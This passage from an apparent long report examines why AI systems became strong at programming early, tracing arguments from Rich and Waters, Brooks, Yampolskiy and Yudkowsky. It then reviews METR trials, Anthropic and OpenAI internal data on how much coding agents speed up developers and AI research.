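Rich and Waters illustrated the gaps with a large company that needs a new accounting system. A manager asks for it in a few vague sentences. An accountant turns these into detailed requirements, an analyst turns the requirements into a specification, and a programmer turns the specification into code. Even the programmer needs to know some accounting, or the system probably won't work. A machine that accepted brief requests on any subject would have to be an expert in every subject. In 1992, Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that AI was anywhere near this.

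Longer requests have gaps too. Rich and Waters described a cash machine withdrawal: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount. The description leaves out what the screens should look like, how to protect stored passwords from dishonest bank staff, and what to do if the connection to the bank fails. They concluded that the programmer has to make a good-faith effort to do what the client meant, much as parties to a contract do.

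Programmers need to know the subject even when the request consists of equations. Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* examines programs that the oil-services company Schlumberger used to interpret measurements from wells. One program had to work out what the rock was made of, but it had only four equations for five unknowns, so there was no single solution. A specialist knows that silt is essentially ground-up quartz and that the instruments can't tell the two apart. Treating them as one material leaves four unknowns, which the program can solve for. In a typical program, only about a quarter of the calculating code did the main calculation. The rest handled special situations, such as a result that put more water in the rock than its pores could hold.

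The best-known case for treating decisions as the hard part comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system. His paper *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as having to write machine instructions by hand. Essential difficulties come from the ideas in the program, including what data it keeps and what it should do in each situation. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," he wrote. Better tools mostly help with saying it. If saying it takes half of a programmer's time, a tool that did it instantly would only double the programmer's output. Such a tool could give a tenfold gain only if saying it took nine-tenths of the time.

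Brooks did not expect AI to change this. Automatic programming already worked for a few tasks, such as sorting, because a few numbers describe each problem and programmers know many ways to solve it and clear rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend such techniques to ordinary software.

He also explained why larger programs are harder to build. Programmers merge similar parts of a program into one, so a larger program has more different parts, not just more copies. Those parts affect one another, and ten parts form 45 pairs while a hundred form 4,950. Somebody has to keep the whole design in view, or a change in one place will break something in another.

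Brooks himself argued only that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Other people went further and concluded that programming needs general intelligence.

### Two meanings of "AI-complete"

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if they think it is as hard as building general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo proposed the term in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes the hardest problems in a certain large class. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" human-level intelligence, and gives vision and natural language as examples.

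The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a blog post by a veteran programmer, applies the term to programming, which it ranks among the hardest things people can do. The author's mentor had worked on PSI, an automatic programming project at Stanford University. The mentor thought automatic programming failed because nobody could build the part that understood requests in English without solving the general problem of AI.

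"Programming is AI-complete" can mean that general intelligence is enough for programming, so a machine that can do whatever people do can also program. Hardly anyone disputes this. It can also mean that programming requires general intelligence. Only this stronger claim gives a reason to expect machines to learn programming late in AI's development, and a machine that programs well but lacks many other human abilities would refute it.

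Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to make the idea precise. He imagined a "human oracle" that can solve any problem that some person can solve. A problem is AI-complete, by his definition, if it meets two conditions:

- The oracle can solve it.
- A computer can quickly translate every other problem the oracle can solve into it.

In the Turing test, a machine must answer a judge's questions well enough to pass for a person. The test meets both conditions because the judge may ask about anything. Chess fails the second condition because very few questions can be expressed on a chessboard.

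Yampolskiy then argued that programming is "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. Suppose a machine can complete every programming assignment. When the judge in a Turing test makes a remark, the machine can be given the assignment "write a program that replies to this remark as an average person would". Running that program produces a suitable reply, so the machine can also pass the Turing test.

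This argument works only for a machine that can complete *every* assignment, including that odd one. A machine that did all the jobs companies pay programmers for might still fail that assignment, so the argument doesn't rule out an excellent programmer without general intelligence. Today a coding agent could attempt the assignment by writing a few lines of code that pass the judge's remark to a language model.

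Yampolskiy's everyday example is closer to real programming. Students asked to write a tic-tac-toe program know without being told that it should make its move in less than a minute. They know this from common sense, which Rich and Waters thought a machine would lack.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, thought that machines might excel at programming before they matched people at everything else. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he hoped to reach smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI", a system that improves itself. It would have a "codic cortex", a component that perceives code the way the brain's visual cortex perceives images. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), he explained that this component would notice small features of a program, and then the larger patterns they form, but would not turn goals into designs.

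Yudkowsky argued that people program badly because their ancestors never had to do it, so evolution gave them no sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. He thought a machine that had such a sense, worked quickly and never got bored might beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. It could then rewrite the programs behind its other abilities.

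Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007), written several years before it was published. He thought a seed AI would need some general intelligence, not just skill at programming, before it could improve itself much, and that people would do nearly all the work in the early stages.

The Foresight post is a reply to Yudkowsky. Its author agreed that computers are much faster than people at the bookkeeping in programming, but saw no reason to expect the same advantage in designing new concepts or understanding what a program is about. To improve its own code significantly, an AI would have to outdo thousands of human specialists.

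Yudkowsky was right that programming could develop ahead of other abilities, but nobody built a codic cortex. Language models learned code with the same network and training task as English. They also gained abilities in a different order from the one he planned, since GPT-3 could write about almost any subject when it could barely program.

### A contest problem, a bank and a vague wish

Programming jobs differ in how much knowledge they require, how many decisions they involve and how large the programs are. Contest problems require little knowledge, the organisers decide what the program should do, and solutions are short, so the contestant's main task is to invent a method. AlphaCode ranked close to the middle of the contestants in 2021, although it had trained only on program code and contest problems and could do little else. Contest programming therefore doesn't need general intelligence.

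Suppose a bank wants to move an old system from COBOL to Java, a newer language. The old program shows most of what the new one should do, and an agent can run both on the same past transactions and compare the results. For example, COBOL programs usually store money as exact decimal amounts, while Java's ordinary type for fractions stores approximations, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3. A translation that used this type might get some balances wrong by a cent, and the comparison would reveal the error.

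The main difficulty is size, because a system like a bank's can have millions of lines of code. Agents have rebuilt a 61,000-line program from its behaviour alone, so they can evidently keep a fairly large design consistent. They don't have to hold it all in memory, because they can search the code, keep notes and rerun the tests after every change. But a bank's system may be a hundred times as large and exchange data with many other programs.

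Knowledge and decisions matter again when the old system is wrong. Brooks warned that clients who ask for a new system that works like their old one never want exactly that. Suppose the comparison shows that the old program has always miscalculated the interest on accounts closed on 29 February. A test based on the old program would reward copying the error, but whether the agent should copy or correct it depends on the law, on what the bank has promised its customers and on whether some other program already corrects the figures.

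A vague request raises all the difficulties at once. Suppose a dentist wants "something so patients can book online". The program has to allow more time for a root canal than for a check-up, stop two patients from booking the same appointment and keep medical details private, although the dentist mentioned none of this. Rich and Waters were right that a system needs such knowledge. A language model learns it in pretraining and can use it to make reasonable assumptions, which is roughly the good-faith effort they asked for.

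Decisions are harder to hand over. Like Parnas, Brooks thought that clients can't specify a program correctly until they have tried it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. Coding agents make prototypes very cheap, so they help with the part of the work that Brooks considered essential as well as with writing the code. But the dentist still has to try each version and say what is wrong with it. Even the best human programmer would have to ask the dentist the same questions, because no programmer, however intelligent, can work out everything the dentist wants without asking. Brooks's observation is therefore a good reason to expect clients to remain involved, but a weak reason to think that programmers must be generally intelligent.

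Software engineers have kept making Brooks's point as AI has improved. In *tl;dr* (2024), software engineering researchers wrote that fears of AI taking over their field are overrated, because the field covers much more than programming. Andrej Karpathy, who uses coding agents heavily, now feels he is "becoming a bottleneck" because he has to know what to build and why it is worth building (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

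### Why programming came early

That a machine can program without general intelligence doesn't explain why programming came before so much other work. There are at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once:

- Programmers have published an enormous amount of code.
- Computers can check many programs automatically.
- Programmers do nearly all their work on a computer, where an agent can do it too.
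- Companies will pay a lot for help with programming.
- AI laboratories want to speed up their own work, much of which is programming.

Comparing programming with other fields helps distinguish these explanations. The ratings in this table are rough, and "early" means early compared with most skilled work.

| Field | Public examples | Automatic checks | Work done on a computer | Commercial demand | Did AI become strong early? |
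|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Plentiful | Often quick | Yes | High | Yes |
| Mathematics | Plentiful | Often quick | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Law | Plentiful | Rarely possible | Mostly | High | No |
| Robotics | Scarce | Possible but slow | No | High | No |

Public code best explains how AI models first learned to program. GPT-3 learned simple programming by accident, when OpenAI had no coding product, and Codex did far better after training on much more code. Automatic tests can't explain that improvement, because OpenAI did not use them to reward Codex's attempts.

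Law also has plenty of public text, including court decisions, statutes and commentary. Language models soon learned to write fluent legal prose, but that did not make them reliable. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A computer can check whether a case exists, but not whether an argument will persuade a judge or whether a contract will hold up in a dispute ten years later. Developers can have lawyers or other models grade legal work instead, but lawyers are slow and expensive, and the other models also make mistakes.

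That difference matters for reinforcement learning. Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible and easy to check. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), said that to practise, a model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for success. Code with good tests meets all three conditions.

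Robotics meets the last condition much more easily than the others. Suppose a robot is learning to fold shirts, with a camera checking the result. At two minutes per attempt, it can make 720 attempts a day, and someone or something has to crumple the shirt again each time. A million attempts, the number AlphaCode could make at a single contest problem, would take nearly four years. A company can use many robots or simulate the shirts, but real cloth doesn't behave exactly like simulated cloth. Researchers in 2016 expected laundry to be the easier problem, perhaps because folding a shirt is easy for people.

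Robotics may have come later because practice is slow, but it also had no equivalent of the public code on GitHub. Its delay therefore fits the explanations based on public data and on checking equally well. Law is more useful for separating the two because it has public text to learn from but lacks the checks available for code.

Many mathematics problems have a known answer, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described how models that practised on mathematics and code puzzles learned to break problems into smaller steps. He considered 2025 the year such practice became a major new stage of training. Few companies pay for proofs, so mathematics is evidence that AI can become skilled in a field early without strong commercial demand.

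Demand probably affected how far AI's programming skill pulled ahead of its other skills. Somebody has to build the environments in which models practise, and running them takes a lot of computing power. According to *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, an account of a talk by Karpathy, laboratories built them for code and mathematics because these fields are economically valuable and technically clean. Legal work is also valuable, and most lawyers work on a computer, so without quick ways to check results, these two conditions were evidently not enough to put a field ahead.

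The laboratories' wish to speed up their own work is hard to test as an explanation for AI's early skill at programming, because customers want the same skill. It can't explain GPT-3's accidental ability to program. It also can't be enough by itself, since laboratories would benefit enormously from AI with good research judgement, and METR found models much weaker at that. But the people who build the models are programmers who can recognise bad code and use their own tools every day, which probably helps them find and fix a coding agent's faults faster than those of an AI legal assistant.

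The best explanation is therefore that public code gave language models a start, and practice with automatic checks then took them much further. Demand made that practice worth paying for. Four fields are too few to say how much each cause contributed.

### How much of the old claim survives

This history can be read as refuting the old claim. Coding agents can do weeks of programming, yet the same models can fail at things most adults find trivial. Dubach mentions models that are superb at code but get confused about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, when the car has to come too. Willison quotes Karpathy's contrast between ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, and OpenAI's best coding agent, which spends an hour reorganising a whole code base. This contrast is more striking but is weaker evidence, because the voice mode was running on a much older model.

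Someone who still believes that programming needs general intelligence could reply that coding agents have it, and that it arrived sooner than expected. Whether that is right depends on what the term includes. The best language models have general intelligence if it means being able to discuss and reason about almost any subject, but not if it also includes reliably judging which work is worth doing. They can't do that yet, but they are already excellent programmers.

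Another reading is that the claim is half right, because the best programs now come from general language models and specialised systems have not kept up. FlashFill could edit text in a spreadsheet and AlphaCode could enter programming contests, but neither could have built the dentist's booking system. This also partly supports the mentor in the Foresight post, who thought that automatic programming needed a machine that understood English. The systems that finally wrote programs to order could handle English on almost any subject.

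Some evidence points against this reading, since training Codex on English text first did not improve its final programming performance. But Codex wrote only short functions, for which knowledge of the world matters little. General models may also lead partly because companies have spent much more on them than on specialised ones. Nobody has spent a comparable amount on a model trained only on code, so we don't know how well one would do.

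The old argument equated broad knowledge with general intelligence. Incomplete requests are a good reason to think that a programmer needs broad knowledge, but a much weaker reason to think they need every other human ability. Language models acquired that knowledge from text long before they had the other abilities.

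## How much coding agents speed up people

A coding agent that can do a week's programming may save its user less than a week, because the user still has to explain the job, check the result and often repair it, and may not have needed the program much in the first place. Forecasts about AI research depend heavily on how much agents speed people up. In Kokotajlo's calculation, for example, the Automated Coder arrives a year later if agents now speed people up by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.

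### Time, output and value

"Productivity" can mean the time people save on a given task, the amount they produce or the value of what they produce. Suppose a researcher usually writes 1,000 lines of code in a 40-hour week. One week she spends four hours having an agent build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. She spends the other 36 hours on her usual work, which the agent doesn't speed up.

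- **Time:** Without AI, everything she did that week would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours. She did it in 40, so she seems to work 3.9 times as fast.
- **Output:** The dashboard has 7,100 lines of code, and she wrote another 900 in the remaining hours. That makes 8,000 lines, eight times her usual amount.
- **Value:** The dashboard is handy but not important, and helps her project about as much as five hours of her usual work. Her week is therefore worth 41 hours of usual work instead of 40, a gain of 2.5 per cent.

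The figures differ so much because she would never have spent 120 hours on something worth five. METR (2026) calls this a "Cadillac task", one that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the time saved on such tasks can overstate their value by any amount. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

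The time saved also depends on which tasks one counts. METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The four documents and four code changes she used to finish in a day now take six hours, so she is 8/6, or 1.33 times, as fast at her old mix of tasks. If she still splits her day equally, she now produces four documents and eight code changes. These would take 12 hours without AI, so she is 12/8, or 1.5 times, as fast at her new mix.

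The gain in value should lie between these two figures. Counting only her old tasks leaves out the benefit of doing more of what has become cheap. Counting her new tasks at their former cost gives too much credit for work that was not worth that cost. To put a number on it, METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes. It then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or 1.41 times. The more AI speeds up one kind of work, the further apart the three figures are:

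| Time for one code change | Speed on old tasks | Value | Speed on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour before, 30 minutes with AI | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.5× |
| 5 hours before, 1 hour with AI | 1.67× | 2.24× | 3× |

This ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR's own experiments suggest they often don't know.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools on real work. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to take part. They had contributed to open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

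Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Because they described the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI or split a job into pieces to make their output look larger. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported how long each one took.

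Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with an error range from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. AI helped least on tasks the developers knew well, and developers said it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects.

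Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, who showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

When they could use AI, the developers also wrote 47 per cent more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task. Anyone measuring their productivity in lines of code would have concluded that AI helped a great deal.

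The result applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and to people working on large programs they knew extremely well. An earlier experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues found a 56 per cent speed-up when developers built a basic web server from scratch. The two results are compatible, because someone starting a new program doesn't have years of knowledge about it that the AI lacks. The best model in METR's trial had a time horizon of about an hour, whereas current models can finish jobs that take a person a week. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps now, but it is still the best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

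### Developers who would not give up AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (error range: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

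METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks that way. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

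Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each, so her total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 per cent. If she keeps the two one-hour tasks out of the trial, METR measures only a reduction from 80 hours to 72, or 10 per cent.

Agents also made task times harder to measure. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work, such as how much they tested or documented it, depended on whether they could use AI. In those cases, the times with and without AI weren't for quite the same work.

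METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, and probably by more than the raw data suggest. That seems right, since most of the trial's known problems hid gains from AI. But the trial is only weak evidence of how large the gains were, and it missed the heaviest users of AI, who probably work most like people at AI companies.

### Two models and one script

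One way around the problem is to let every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, 30 November 2026) gave all participants the same job and randomly assigned each to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further.

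People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody could choose the tasks or had to give up AI, so the two main problems of the previous trial did not arise.

The 1.8x figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, and the pilot didn't test how much either model helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this job, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. Measuring the time needed to match a result can also make a small advantage look large. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 got the script to run in 22 minutes after 4.4 hours of work, and needed the rest of the day to get it down to 20. People with Fable 5 would count as 1.8 times as fast if their script ran in 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, only two minutes faster than the other group's script at that point.

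The task also suits AI particularly well, because a script's running time is easy to measure. METR published the work as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. Still, an improvement of this size between models released a few months apart would be considerable, and it shows how quickly any measurement of uplift goes out of date.

### Why people overestimate their gains

Most other estimates come from surveys. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents reported smaller gains, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. For one version of the question, they put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times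 for March 2027.

Part of the gap between speed and value comes from Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. When people estimate how long last month's work would have taken without AI, they include these tasks. METR had expected this to make the gap even bigger.

The 2025 trial found that people also misjudge how long they spend on a single task. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort. People could easily mistake easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

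The results may also be skewed by who responded. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed answered, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have made them too cautious.

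The gains may still be real. The median respondent would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, although METR treats this as weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries and because employers receive much of the benefit.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic employees reported larger gains than the respondents to METR's survey. In March 2026, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Few people outside the company could use that model at the time, so part of the gap between the two surveys may reflect a real difference in productivity gains.

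Anthropic asked about projects its staff would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys include them regardless. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey Anthropic used in a risk report in February gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. A poll of 130 people is large enough for a meaningful median, but it still relies on people's ability to judge their own gains.

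Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Developers in the 2025 trial believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. As a rough guide, the same error at Anthropic would reduce a fourfold gain to about 2.7. Anthropic's error could well be smaller, because its staff have had far more practice with these tools, though some of them may also be counting work of little value.

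Anthropic's figures on code don't depend on anyone's memory. The company puts Claude's share of merged code (code accepted into its main codebase) at more than 80 per cent. If anything, this is too low, because the system that tracks authorship misses some of Claude's work, and the code not credited to Claude includes some that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

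The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed flat for the company's first four years. It started rising in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code, but AI may still write longer programs for the same job, as probably happened in METR's trial.

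Even if every line were as useful as before, engineers would not get eight times as much done, because writing code is only part of their work, as Brooks argued about better tools. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time, doing it eight times as fast makes the engineer less than twice as fast overall.

Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would be unlikely to have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so they were probably worth less than that. But they made the service more reliable for customers, so they were worth much more than the dashboard in the earlier example, a difference that lines of code and hours saved don't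 measure.

Anthropic reports that human review of all this code has become a new bottleneck, and it now has Claude review every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI speeds up the company's research as a whole. That research depends on computing power as well as people. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, even for people who had seen it.

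## What AI research consists of, and what is delegated to agents

How much agents speed up a laboratory depends on which parts of its research they can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks for this purpose. O\*NET is an American database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. In its closest entry to an AI researcher, the first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything such a person does. Epoch AI wanted a finer list, and split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over one part much earlier than another. The tasks fall into six phases:

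- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put people and computers.
- Design experiments and plan the engineering.
- Build the code and datasets.
- Run training and tests, and keep the hardware and the finished models working.
- Analyse the results.
- Communicate findings and decisions.

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic defines leading similarly, and estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both sets of ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and some of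 Anthropic's come from Claude itself.

### One improvement, from idea to training run

Take a laboratory that is considering a new method for adjusting a model's weights, to replace the standard AdamW. The idea might go through the six phases like this:

1. Decide. The research leads have more ideas than GPUs. They choose to test this one and put off a project on better data. None of this is software work.
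2. Design. A researcher plans trials on models with a third of a billion, one billion and three billion weights. She also plans to tune AdamW as carefully as its rival, because a badly tuned AdamW would make the new method look better than it is. Working out how the method will fit into the training program is software work, but planning a fair comparison is science.
3. Build. Engineers add the method to the training program, make it work across many GPUs and write tests to judge the resulting models. This is all software work.
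4. Run. Somebody starts the trials, watches the graphs and restarts whatever crashes. This is mostly software work.
5. Analyse. The new method needs 12 per cent fewer training steps on the smallest model, 9 per cent fewer on the middle one and 6 per cent fewer on the largest. Plotting these results is software work, but interpreting them takes research judgement. If the saving keeps shrinking by three points each time the model triples in size, it will disappear at 27 billion weights. Three results are very few to base that on.
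6. Communicate. The researcher presents the results to the people in charge of the main training run, who have to decide whether to pay for a larger trial.

If the larger trial goes well, engineers merge the method into the main training program and someone monitors the run for weeks. Most of the hours in this example go into software, but whether they are well spent depends on two judgements that are not software work: which idea to test and whether to believe the result.

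### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to study its own researchers in September 2026. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Before June, the organisation's agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

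One researcher could reach 3.1 agent-workdays by running four agents for a little over six hours each. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends five hours failing to fix a bug adds 30 times as much to the total as one that fixes it in ten minutes.

Use has kept growing, reaching an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in the figures OpenAI published in November. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 a day to $23,000. Emberson found about the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase may come from more expensive models, or from models that produce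 more text for the same job.

In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more of every kind of work, and noticeably more technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which makes planning look smaller than it is, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for a single trial may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. So the small share for planning probably does mean that people delegate little of this work.

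The growth in technical help from agents is also reflected in how often OpenAI staff ask colleagues for help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, people did not take their questions to another channel staffed by humans.

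### How often agents succeed

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent classify tasks that researchers had given to coding agents and judge whether each attempt had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. The results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours the coding agents, since they tend to do best on work with a clear outcome.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI defines an "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs occasional correction can still meet that definition, and OpenAI has announced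 that it reached this goal.

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It used an updated method, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for success without any human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
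|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The simple version of METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *t*, its 50 per cent horizon is

h = t × p / (1 − p)

For a typical three-hour task in October, this gives 3 × 0.46/0.54, or about 2.6 hours. For a typical six-hour task, it gives 3.2 hours. The March figures give about 54 minutes in both cases. The horizon on OpenAI's own work therefore roughly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

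But the level is much lower, at less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's working week on METR's tasks. This gap is better established than the growth rate, because Naam also found a gap but measured much slower growth inside OpenAI.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also explain part of the growth. OpenAI estimates that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code for inference and serving (running finished models and delivering their answers). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and a fifth of the jobs were monitoring, agents would succeed 36 per cent of the time. If researchers then noticed what agents were good at and raised the share of monitoring to half, the success rate would rise to 52 per cent even if the agents had not improved.

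The success rate can also understate agents' improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder jobs. OpenAI warns that its figures do not isolate changes in ability. Changes in which tasks researchers delegate are unlikely to explain the whole rise, though, because agents also improved quickly over these months on METR's tasks, which OpenAI's researchers do not choose.

### Weak scores in core engineering

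A simple account of automating AI research is that agents will take over the programming first and the scientific thinking later. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that the researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 shared this view. They agreed unanimously that automation over the next five years would centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

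They have been right so far about planning, which people still mostly do themselves. But the score of 25 per cent is for writing inference code, which is central to an AI laboratory's engineering. This code spreads a model over many chips, groups users' requests so that the chips don't sit idle, and stores intermediate results for reuse. It matters for research as well as customers, because slow inference code delays the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

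Agents might find this code hard because it has to be fast as well as correct, and some faults appear only under heavy load, so a quick test can miss them. Much of the best code of this kind is also private, which leaves less for models to learn from. Monitoring a training run mainly involves reading graphs and logs and noticing when something looks wrong. That takes experience, but the agent doesn't have to build anything.

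Comparing the two scores may be unfair, because the serving jobs may have been longer or harder, and watching a run in which nothing goes wrong may count as a success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as failing at 75 per cent of the serving jobs. That is too harsh, because OpenAI counted only success without human help, and agents may have completed some of the rest after a person stepped in.

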